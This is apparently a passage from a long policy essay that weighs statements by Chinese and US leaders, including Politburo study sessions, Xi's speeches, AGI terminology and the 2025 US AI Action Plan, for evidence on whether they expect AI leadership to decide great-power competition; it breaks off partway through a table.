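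The second session came in April 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that impressed foreign experts and after more than two years of US chip controls. Xi now put more weight on self-reliance, calling for China to master high-end chips and basic software so that foreigners could not cut off the systems its AI runs on. In the passages that Rinehart quotes, Xi lists China's strengths as rich data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a huge market. These would help a country adopt AI, and they don't include a lead in research. Xi also asked for AI education at every level of schooling, which is close to what Jeffrey Ding recommends to governments that want to benefit from a general-purpose technology.

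Two specialists in DigiChina's forum on the session read the same official summary differently. Paul Triolo thought that Xi's call for self-reliance responded to what the leadership "likely sees as an existential threat from falling behind", and concluded that for the Politburo it was "game on for AI supremacy". Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since earlier Party statements. The summary does not mention large language models, AGI or superintelligence, and the invited expert, Zheng Nanning, was an older researcher known for computer vision. Triolo relies on the context, especially the American controls, while Toner relies on the summary's wording, which fits the middle claim. A country under chip controls would want its own chips whether or not its leaders thought that AI would decide who leads the world.

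However, the absence of AGI from the summary is weak evidence that the leaders did not discuss it, because summaries can leave out a lot. In the official summary of the 30 January 2026 session on "future industries", translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asks officials to guard against "related risks" without naming them. Four months later, Qiushi printed the speech itself, in which the first risk he names is technology getting out of control.

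The two AI sessions differed most on safety. In 2025 Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, wrote in the forum that the leadership had never described AI's risks this way before. Xi asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies, but the summary doesn't say which dangers he meant.

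### AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan

In August 2025 the State Council set numerical targets for AI adoption. Under its *Opinion of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* of the "AI Plus" initiative, AI agents, smart devices and similar applications should reach over 70% penetration by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, the goal that VandeHei cites. By 2035 China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy and intelligent society". The initiative covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

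These headline targets measure how widely people use AI, and China could meet them with models that are a year behind the best American ones. How hard they are to meet depends on what officials count. If a new phone with a built-in assistant qualifies, ordinary phone sales would bring China much closer to the targets.

The AI Plus document nevertheless contains some of the grandest official language about AI. In it, the State Council says it wants AI to bring a revolutionary leap in the productive forces and deep changes in the relations of production. In Marxist theory, such changes move a society from one historical stage to the next, so to Party officials the phrase suggests much more than a successful industry. It is good evidence for the economic half of the middle claim, in which AI gains its power by spreading through the whole economy.

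The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, covers 2026 to 2030. In the proposals that set its direction the previous October, the Party called for the full implementation of AI Plus, for AI to lead a change in how scientists do research, and for China to seize the commanding heights of AI's "industrial applications". In 2017 the State Council had wanted the commanding heights of AI "technology", so the emphasis had moved further towards adoption.

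Chinascope's *Xinhua* summarises a Xinhua article which reports that the word "intelligent" appears 16 times in the draft plan, in connection with industry, culture, public services and social governance. This suggests that planners see uses for AI almost everywhere, but it is little evidence of whether they expect AI leadership to be decisive.

### The "epoch-making" speech of January 2026

Xi's best-known phrase about AI, "epoch-making technological transformation", comes from a speech to ministers and provincial leaders on 20 January 2026 at the Central Party School in Beijing, which trains senior officials. He uses this annual speech to interpret the latest meeting of the Party's Central Committee and discuss the year's priorities, according to *Xi wants top officials focused on manufacturing* (2026) by the policy research firm Trivium China. Tom's Hardware, relaying a South China Morning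 Post report, quoted the phrase and said Xi compared AI with the industrial revolution and the early internet. It also reported that he listed AI with quantum computing and biotechnology as a frontier technology.

The phrase "epoch-making" does not appear in the version of the speech that Qiushi printed on 30 April. In that version, Xi calls AI the leading example of a technological revolution that is changing how people produce, live, learn and work, but that also brings some hidden dangers. He gives AI and the decline of China's population as two examples of changing conditions. He presents AI as very important, but does not say it is more important than the population decline.

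Xi may still have used the phrase. Party editors can revise a speech before they publish it, and another quotation in the Tom's Hardware article, a warning against rushing in all at once, closely matches the printed text. But the phrase is second-hand, and the Party left it out of the version it circulated. Even if the quotation is accurate, the speech supports at most the middle claim, not the strong one. The steam engine was epoch-making too, and Britain had it first, but other countries built their own and some later overtook Britain.

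Xi's warnings in the speech are better evidence of what he believes, because they could slow down work on AI. He told officials to develop new industries according to local conditions and not to abandon traditional ones. He also asked them to weigh the costs of infrastructure against its returns, and not to waste money by building too far ahead of need. A leader who expected the first country with AGI to gain permanent supremacy soon would probably accept some wasted data centres in order to move faster. But Xi might hold that belief and still restrain the provinces, if he thought competition between them was a poor way to win and wanted to concentrate resources elsewhere. The warnings are therefore only moderate evidence against the strong claim.

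In his New Year's Eve address three weeks earlier, Xi celebrated China's progress in AI and chips, according to Fortune's *Xi touts China's AI chip wins in triumphant New Year's speech* (2025). The address is weaker evidence of his views on AI's strategic importance, because national leaders usually report good news on such occasions, whether or not they consider it strategically important.

### The Shanghai address of July 2026

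Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first time attending in person, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026). His most detailed earlier remarks on AI had been made public only as summaries of Politburo sessions, but Xinhua published this speech in full. The audience included foreign officials.

In *Full text*, the official English version of his speech, Xi (2026) compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and asked "How to get along with thinking machines?" Most of the speech concerned international cooperation. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, and said China would help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. He also announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, had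 been set up in Shanghai.

Xi called for AI development to be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo. Johanna Costigan wrote in DigiChina's forum on the speech that such lines were meant for the many countries without frontier AI companies of their own, not for policymakers in Washington. Like Putin's warning in Yaroslavl against monopoly, Xi's call is weak evidence of what he believes, because a country in second place gains from opposing a monopoly whatever its leader thinks about AI.

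Xi also called on countries to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China found this notable because of speculation that Chinese companies would soon stop releasing their models openly, both because they want to earn more from them and because powerful open models are riskier. She also saw a strategic motive, since the popularity of free Chinese models gives Beijing a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

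A government that believed the strong claim would be reluctant to let anyone download its best models, so China's support for open source is evidence against that belief. The evidence is weak, because a country whose models trail the American ones gives away less than the leader would by publishing them. The policy may also change. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, noted media reports that China might restrict access to some of its open models.

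On safety, Xi said that AI must be a "trusted tool" and remain "always under human control". He added that, because the technology is advancing so quickly, countries should keep improving their measures to prevent "loss of control". The Chinese term, *shikong* (失控), can also describe a vehicle or a situation that is out of control. According to Arcesati, this is the first time Xi is known to have applied the term specifically to AI. She was not sure that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by "loss of control". In Chinese policy, "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she found no clear sign that the leadership worries about AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

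Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group linked the change to China's progress. She argued that when Chinese models were well behind, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. By July those models seemed close to the frontier, and Xi had discussed AI safety at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

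The passage on loss of control makes it slightly more likely that Xi expects AI to become very powerful, since few people worry about losing control of a weak tool. But it is little evidence that he holds the strong claim. A superintelligence that its makers could not control would give them no lasting advantage over their rivals, so anyone who takes that danger seriously has reason to doubt that the first to build one would win. The address as a whole clearly supports the weak claim. It is compatible with the middle claim, but Xi was unlikely to use a speech about partnership to predict that one country would lead the rest for decades.

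### Is AI singled out?

Chinese officials describe many technologies in competitive terms, so their phrases about AI mean little until compared with what they say about other fields. The session on future industries is a good test because it took place only ten days after the "epoch-making" speech. Xi named quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain–computer interfaces, embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and 6G mobile networks.

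| Official wording | Used of AI | Used of other technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Seize or occupy the "commanding heights" | 2017 plan; Party proposals, October 2025 | Future industries, January 2026 |
| Grasp the "initiative" | 2017 plan | Future industries, January 2026 |
| "Disruptive" | 2017 plan | Future industries, January 2026 |
| Risk of "loss of control" | Shanghai address, July 2026 | Future industries, January 2026 |
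| "Extraordinary measures" for "decisive breakthroughs" | Not directly | Chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, in the Party proposals |
| Comparison with steam power, electricity and the internet | Shanghai address, July 2026 | Not in the January 2026 session |

The first four phrases do not distinguish AI from the other fields. "Commanding heights" is standard Party language for a technology in which China wants to be ahead, including hydrogen and 6G, so its use for AI does not show that Xi thinks leadership in AI will decide who leads the world.

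The most urgent wording in the table applies to semiconductors and other goods that foreign governments can block from sale to China. "Decisive" here describes the progress the Party wants, and does not mean that chips will determine the balance of power. The urgency is partly about AI, since advanced models need advanced chips. But the list also includes machine tools and scientific instruments, so a general fear of foreign restrictions explains the urgency better than a race to build AGI does.

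The Politburo's choice of study topics should be interpreted with the same caution. It also held study sessions on blockchain in October 2019 and quantum technology in October 2020, and few people would now infer from the blockchain session that Xi thought blockchain was strategically decisive. The current Politburo has spent about a quarter of its sessions on technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026).

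AI does stand out for the sustained attention it gets from China's leaders. It has had two Politburo sessions of its own, a national plan running to 2030, a separate programme to spread it through the economy and an international organisation based in Shanghai. Xi also presents it as the main example of the current technological revolution and compares it with steam power, electricity and the internet, which changed every industry. This is better evidence for the middle claim than any of the competitive phrases, although those earlier inventions transformed the world mainly by spreading through it.

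## Whether Chinese leaders expect AGI to decide the contest

Xi Jinping's public remarks on AI fit the middle claim, but they don't show whether he and his colleagues expect AGI to settle the competition with the United States. Foreign specialists have argued about this since 2023, usually by asking whether China is "racing to AGI". That question mixes up three views. A leader might want China to build AGI, expect AGI within a few years, or think that the first country to build it will stay ahead for good. Only the last view amounts to the strong claim, and most of the evidence in the debate concerns the first two.

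### The Chinese term for AGI

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), literally "general artificial intelligence". Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators sometimes write "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on the context. The choice matters because "general-purpose" could mean a chatbot that drafts letters and also writes code, which already existed in 2023, rather than AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, which did not.

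William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at CSET, think that foreigners make too much of the ambiguity. They told The Diplomat that Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. Their team studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the terms interchangeably and often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. This is good evidence of what researchers mean, but weaker evidence of what officials mean, since officials rarely used the term before ChatGPT made it fashionable.

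Businesses have since used the term "AGI" even more loosely. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype by calling itself "all about bubbles". She advises anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI to specify which meaning of AGI and whose opinion they have in mind.

### The Politburo's sentence of April 2023

The Politburo first used the term "general AI" in the published summary of a regular meeting on the economy on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. According to CGTN's *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023), the leaders called for more electric car chargers, more energy storage and a better power grid. Then, in one sentence, they asked officials to attach importance to general AI, create an innovative environment for it and prevent risks, before moving on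 to fiscal policy and housing. Jiang and Feng's report in the South China Morning Post was more dramatic than the summary, presenting the sentence as China's leaders going public with their concerns about AGI.

Party newspapers usually explain such phrases afterwards, and People's Daily did so within months. Readers disagree about what its article shows. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer", who thinks that China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic". The Skeptic cites the article as proof that the leaders meant only AI that can do many tasks, as opposed to "specialised" AI that does one. But *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) quotes a passage in which People's Daily describes general AI in more ambitious terms, as "also known as strong AI" and able to draw inferences as people do.

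Other Chinese definitions of AGI also go beyond a chatbot. The table lists the two from 2023 with later ones from Huanqiu (a state-run news site), Alibaba's chief executive, and the laboratories described in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

| Date | Who defined the term | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People's Daily | AI that generalises as people do and solves new problems creatively |
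| 2023 | Economic Daily, a state newspaper | A system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability" |
| May 2025 | Huanqiu | A system that can set and complete its own tasks in complex, changing surroundings |
| September 2025 | Eddie Wu of Alibaba | A system with human-level general cognitive abilities |
| Summer 2026 | Chinese AI laboratories | AI that is "smart enough to do human work" |

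So the Skeptic is wrong to treat the Chinese term as harmless. But none of these definitions includes a lasting advantage for whoever reaches general AI first, and what officials did after April 2023 suggests that they had nearer-term goals in mind. Nurmamat's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* summarises another People's Daily commentary, which listed office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting as uses of general AI. The industry ministry made general AI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, those projects aimed to build data centres with just 1,024 advanced chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

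Beijing's city government was more ambitious. It planned to subsidise and pool computing power for developers of large models, whose needs it called "urgent". It also wanted research on aligning models with human intentions. In 2023, Heide saw a clear shift towards the technology that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing. China's leaders most likely wanted Chinese equivalents of ChatGPT and its successors. They may also have discussed human-level AI, as the Believer supposes, but we can't tell what they concluded from one sentence in an economic summary.

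### The case from official texts

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) makes the fullest argument that the Party is pursuing AGI. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published it in October 2025. Johnson first cites the 2017 plan's line about mathematical theory for general AI and Xi's 2018 call for scientists to venture into AI's "uncharted zones". In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Anhui and Inner Mongolia hosted general AI competitions in 2023, and in April 2025 Shanghai divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. Johnson concludes that AGI has gone from a distant prospect to an explicit policy goal.

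Johnson also argues that the Party wants both applications and AGI, because applications bring growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research could give China general AI under its own control. This answers the most common sceptical argument, that Beijing concentrates on applications and therefore isn't interested in AGI. Johnson seems right, since a government can put AI in every hospital and still fund AGI research. The adoption targets in AI Plus are therefore poor evidence that Beijing has no interest in AGI.

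Johnson's argument is weaker where it relies on texts that don't mention AGI. Johnson writes that the AI Plus document "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark for modernisation, but Chan points out that the document doesn't refer directly to AGI. Johnson also treats the industry ministry's interest in "general large models" as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy, but "general" in that passage distinguishes ordinary large models from those made for a single industry.

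In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo to 占领先机、赢得优势 in AI. Johnson translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", but the Chinese has no word for "decisive". *Xianji* (先机) is the advantage of moving early. Elsewhere in the same article, Johnson translates the phrase as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage", which is closer and supports the middle claim at most.

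Local plans are also hard to interpret because, as Chan finds, they use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably and offer the same support for computing power, data and applications under either name. Once the Politburo had used the term AGI, provincial officials had good reason to apply it to projects already under way. The Beijing institute is better evidence because its backers made general AI its purpose when they founded it, three years before the Politburo used the term.

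Hannas and Chang add that China may be pursuing AGI through approaches that foreigners aren't watching. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) had already surveyed several theoretical paths to general AI. In May 2025, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reported that China's top state-funded institutes were exploring alternatives to large models, including AI that learns through a physical body. If China is pursuing AGI this way, its lack of giant data centres is weaker evidence about its intentions than sceptics think. But a government that funds several approaches probably isn't sure that any of them will produce AGI soon. The institutes' work shows that the Chinese state wants AGI and will pay for research into it, but not that the state expects AGI to arrive shortly or to settle the rivalry with the United States.

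### Founders and scientific advisers

The heads of China's AI companies are much less ambiguous about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", using the English acronym. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". In September 2025 Eddie Wu said that AGI was certain and would be the starting point for self-improving superintelligence. His stated reason was commercial. Wages make up about half of global GDP, so he argued that AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. But ChinaTalk reported in early 2025 that Baidu's Robin Li had said the most powerful AI was still "far from AGI".

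These founders have met China's leaders. Within weeks of DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Liang had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Yan Junjie of MiniMax, which also wants to build AGI, met Li in early 2026, according to Chan. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate calls the meetings with Liang serious state recognition. The Skeptic replies that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD had the best seats at Xi's meeting, and that Li's talk with Liang was supposedly about the government's annual work report. In the finished report, the government promised wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers, but not AGI. An earlier premier had courted Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, years before regulators cracked down on the company.

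The meetings make it very likely that Xi and Li have heard the case for AGI from people who believe it, but they may not have accepted it. By the summer of 2026, DeepSeek was partly state-owned, according to Asia Society. A stake in the company is a stronger commitment than a meeting, but a government could want one in a national champion for prestige or to monitor it.

Scientific advisers are closer to China's leaders, and one of them nearly claimed that leading in AI would decide the contest. Gao Wen, who directs Pengcheng Laboratory and has briefed Xi on AI, published an article in People's Daily on 24 February 2025. *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* calls AI "a strategic high ground in great power competition", in Sinocism's translation. But the benefit Gao describes there is fairly modest, since he says the country that takes the lead will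 have more say on the international stage.

In a later passage of the full Chinese text, republished by Laoyaoba, Gao writes that the world is moving from weak AI to strong AI. He says that in the longer term strong AI will have disruptive effects on everything, and that whoever breaks through first will hold the leading role (主导权, *zhudaoquan*) in future development. This is better evidence for the Believer's view than the line about high ground that ChinaTalk quotes, because it ties the leading role to being first.

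Even so, Gao does not say that rivals could never catch up. He also recommends developing open-source models with developers around the world, which seems inconsistent with guarding an irreversible lead. He runs a laboratory, which could benefit from the additional computing infrastructure and state research support he calls for. People's Daily printed the article in a series on studying Xi's thought, so the editors presumably saw nothing in it that the leadership would reject, but this is much weaker evidence of Xi's views than a statement by Xi himself.

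Other advisers are more doubtful. In a September 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. These advisers considered current methods a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*, an August 2026 article in a Chinese computing journal, argues that it is not and advocates "trustworthy and usable AI" instead.

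### The case that Beijing is not racing

ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic in its debate. It found no clear evidence in early 2025 that senior policymakers expected AGI within years, and no sign of a centralised project to build it. *Full Stack*, a June 2025 report by Chan, Smith and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, concluded that policymakers were not focused on winning a race to AGI, although DeepSeek and some other companies were. The Wire China essay agreed that September, as did an article by Chan in February 2026. These four findings are not all independent, because Chan also led the RAND study and his article relies on ChinaTalk for part of its account of the Politburo's sentence.

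Chan writes that people in American discussions often worry that the first country to reach AGI will have an insurmountable advantage, whereas in China there seems to be a view that China could quickly follow and even overtake. At a conference at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that Chinese teams can rapidly replicate a technical path once someone has shown that it works, as they did with electric cars. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, made the same point about the internet.

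Anyone who believes this rejects the strong claim, however much they want AGI. Evidence of this belief is therefore more informative than silence about AGI or enthusiasm for factory robots, which are compatible with almost any private belief. But Yao and Yang are scientists, not leaders. Chan infers that leaders think similarly because they treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, but officials could do so for other reasons.

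Chan doubts that Beijing is secretly racing to build AGI, partly because officials and founders use the Chinese term for AGI so openly. He also sees little sign of the actions he would expect from a racing government. Such a government would pull scattered computing power together, but the head of China's National Data Administration describes the national computing network as a long-term project to make better use of fragmented resources. It would stop companies from giving away their best models, but Beijing was promoting open release. It would also have bought foreign chips with less hesitation. Beijing might be able to run a secret laboratory without changing any of these policies, so Chan's evidence counts more against an industry-wide mobilisation than against a smaller hidden project.

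China's licensing rules are weak evidence that its leaders are in no hurry. ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that Baidu showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators before releasing it to the general public. A government that expected AGI to decide the contest would want to avoid losing months. But the rules held up the public release, and Baidu could presumably go on improving the model while it waited. A government that wanted powerful AI but feared what chatbots might tell its citizens would impose much the same rules.

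### Ding Xuexiang at Davos

The most senior Chinese official to address the idea of a race directly was Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, the Party's top body. When asked at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025 how AI could benefit all humanity, he said that China would not "engage in excessive international competition", according to the official English summary, Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). Geopolitechs's translation has "unrestrained" instead of "excessive", but either word still allows for a good deal of competition.

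Ding compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver won't dare to accelerate without working brakes. He warned that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He also said that AI was bringing "revolutionary transformation" rather than gradual progress, a remark that sceptics tend to leave out when they quote him.

The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate dismisses Ding's remark as diplomacy intended to avoid alarming Washington. This is a good objection, because a leader would want to reassure foreigners at Davos whether or not he was racing. What officials say at home is better evidence. In August 2025, Zhang Kailin of the National Development and Reform Commission told reporters in China that the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI, Fortune (2025) reported. Zhang's words closely match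 Ding's, so the phrase isn't only for foreigners. But Zhang was talking about provinces that waste money by copying one another's projects, which is almost no evidence about whether Beijing would hold back against the United States. Ding's remark is therefore only weak evidence about whether China is racing.

### What changed in 2026

Most of the sceptical assessments predate July 2026, when Kimi K3 appeared to bring China level with the best public American models. Official language had already begun to shift. The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, though the 2017 plan had used the Chinese term, only in its list of research topics.

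Trivium China thinks the five-year plan's cautious verb, "explore", suggests that Beijing is not convinced that making current models bigger is the only route to general AI, and may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on an online forum, criticizes the plan for giving less than half a sentence in 140 pages to what the post considers the most important invention in history. A government that expected AGI to decide the contest could have hidden its priorities, but then it had no need to mention AGI at all. According to GMF's *China's Next Technology Push*, the plan prioritizes spreading AI through the economy over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

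Specialists disagree about how exceptional Beijing considers AI. Chan wrote in February that policymakers treat it as a powerful general-purpose technology rather than a break in human history. Shortly before the plan was adopted, Arcesati judged in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that for Beijing it is "unlike any other general-purpose technology". Both descriptions fit the middle claim, and neither requires AGI.

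Company leaders went further than officials. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November they were openly discussing recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. Zhipu (Z.AI) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the concept "a very plain idea". The post gives the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. Wu's September 2025 speech is an exception.

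Scepticism about AI also survived in China. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected Donald Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence" for AI in September, but this was politeness during a diplomatic thaw. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises a blunter article by the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who argued that AI had raised productivity mainly among data centre operators and software developers, and that models were still confined to repetitive tasks that people can spell out. By October 2026 that was a poor description of the best models, but it shows that doubts about the technology remained respectable in Chinese policy journals. VandeHei wrote on 24 September, shortly before Trump and Xi met, that Chinese officials wanted above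 all the kind of AI use that they could "monitor and steer".

### Does fear of losing control imply belief in powerful AI?

The newest evidence comes from Chinese leaders' warnings about AI. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that people who don't believe in transformative AI have no reason to worry that it could destroy humanity. On this view, a leader who voices that worry may expect transformative AI even if his plans don't mention it.

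The inference works for extinction, since a weak tool could hardly wipe out humanity. It is much weaker for "loss of control", the phrase Xi applied to AI in Shanghai in July 2026. Officials can lose control of a chatbot that insults the Party, or of an agent that corrupts a company's accounts, and neither has to be smarter than a person. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati noted that Xi separated "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which could mean that he worries about flaws in the design of the models. But she also pointed to an essay published the day before in Qiushi, the Party's main journal, which described human control as including the ability to preserve human judgement and power in an age of AI. That is a broader and less technical worry than a machine escaping its makers' control.

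Safety language also has diplomatic uses. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu noted that more than 200 AI researchers and former heads of state had called for international red lines on AI in 2025. She argued that as Chinese models improve, China's leaders have more reason to show such people that they share these concerns, especially in countries where Chinese companies hope to find users.

An article that Qiushi published on 16 November 2026 is harder to dismiss. According to jacquesthibs, it warned that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI with aims that people never wanted it to have, and that humanity might not survive this. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.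 The article may also express the journal's own view without signalling a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down.

Still, the strong claim depends on an intelligence explosion, and the Party's own journal had now treated one as a serious possibility. This makes it more likely that at least some people near the leadership expect AI to become extraordinarily powerful. It is much weaker evidence for the strong claim, because a country that lost control of its own AI would not win the contest.

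## US presidents and strategy documents on AI leadership

American presidents talk about winning in AI far more openly than Xi Jinping does. Joe Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and Donald Trump has promised "dominance". But most of the documents they signed make the middle claim or a weaker one. The remarks closest to the strong claim are mostly informal ones by Trump and officials of both administrations, and those officials disagree about whether AGI is near.

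### From the 2019 order to Biden's memorandum

Trump set out his first AI strategy in the executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 11 February 2019). He called continued American leadership in AI "of paramount importance" to the country's economic and national security. Few people would use "paramount" for one technology among many, so this goes a little beyond the weak claim. But Trump did not say what would happen to a country that came second, or how long a lead would last. He also provided no new money and asked agencies to prioritize AI within their existing research budgets.

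The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence went further in its final report of March 2021. Congress had created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and to double spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. These recommendations express the middle claim. The commission was an advisory body, so its report is better evidence of what leaders were told than of what they believed.

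They also rejected a comparison that the Trump administration later adopted, writing that the contest was "not like the space race to the moon". They preferred Thomas Edison's description of electricity as a "field of fields". Unlike a moon race, which ends when somebody lands, electricity can keep benefiting countries for a century.

Biden's main statement on AI and national power was a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, addressed to his Cabinet and the security agencies. He warned that the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors if the government did not adopt AI quickly and responsibly, which is the middle claim. But the memorandum also told the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to test whether frontier models could automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities. This instruction suggests that the drafters had considered the mechanism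 behind the strong claim.

In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time. The remark is slightly better evidence of what he believed than the same words in a campaign speech, because a departing president has no more budgets to defend. But presidents also often use grand language in farewell addresses, and a technology can be extremely consequential without giving the first country to develop it a permanent lead.

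### "Dominance" in early 2025

On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, Trump signed an order that made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. In 2019 he had used the word "leadership", which sounds weaker. He also applies "dominance" to other industries. Three weeks after the AI order he created a National Energy Dominance Council, and in April he signed an order on restoring America's "maritime dominance" in shipping and shipbuilding. Like "commanding heights" in Chinese Party documents, the word is evidence that he wants to be ahead in AI, but not that he thinks AI matters more than energy or ships.

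At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told foreign leaders and technology executives that the United States led in AI and planned to keep it that way. He said that building, rather than "hand-wringing about safety", would win the future. In a passage that the White House later reused, he called AI "one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Taken literally, that is the weak claim. Vance wanted European governments to stop regulating American technology companies and to buy from them, and he could have made much the same speech for any large export industry, so the speech is weak evidence that he thought AI would decide who leads the world.

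### The AI Action Plan

Trump's advisers published their AI plan, "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. CSET lists its authors as Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, then at the White House science office, was the main staff drafter. Sacks's podcast, All-In, and a technology forum hosted the summit where the plan was launched, so its first audience was probably sympathetic.

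The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with an epigraph from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He says that breakthroughs "in these fields" could reshape the global balance of power. The quotation comes from another order of 23 January 2025, in which Trump re-established a council of science advisers. The original names AI, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology, but an ellipsis in the epigraph removes the last two, so the quotation seems to be about AI alone, despite the plural "fields". Trump's original sentence is closer to the weak claim than the epigraph suggests.

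In the introduction, his advisers write that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". They don't define "ecosystem", but elsewhere they describe American AI as a "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards. They expect AI to transform industry, communication and intellectual life at the same time. This is the middle claim, because they measure success by size, and a country can lose a lead in size.

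Trump's advisers then compare the AI race with the space race. The comparison supports the strong claim less than it seems to, because the Soviet Union never put a cosmonaut on the Moon but remained a nuclear superpower for two decades after the American landing in 1969. The government also ran and paid for Apollo, whereas Trump's advisers leave AI innovation to private companies. They probably chose the comparison because Americans remember winning the space race.

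Some other passages are hard to reconcile with the strong claim. The plan encourages developers to release models that anyone can download, but leaves the decision to them. It also promises that AI will complement Americans' work and not replace it. That would be an odd promise from people who expected AGI, unless they made it only to reassure workers. And the plan says that the risks in American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Someone who expected an irreversible lead would not assume that rivals will soon catch up.

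Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025) counts more than 90 policy actions. The plan's published text has 103 bullet points under its "Recommended Policy Actions" headings, including one that appears twice. The table groups them mainly by heading.

| Subject | Actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AGI or superintelligence | 0 | None |
| Adoption by companies, agencies and the armed forces | 15 | Give federal employees access to frontier language models |
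| Jobs and training | 12 | Expand apprenticeships in AI infrastructure |
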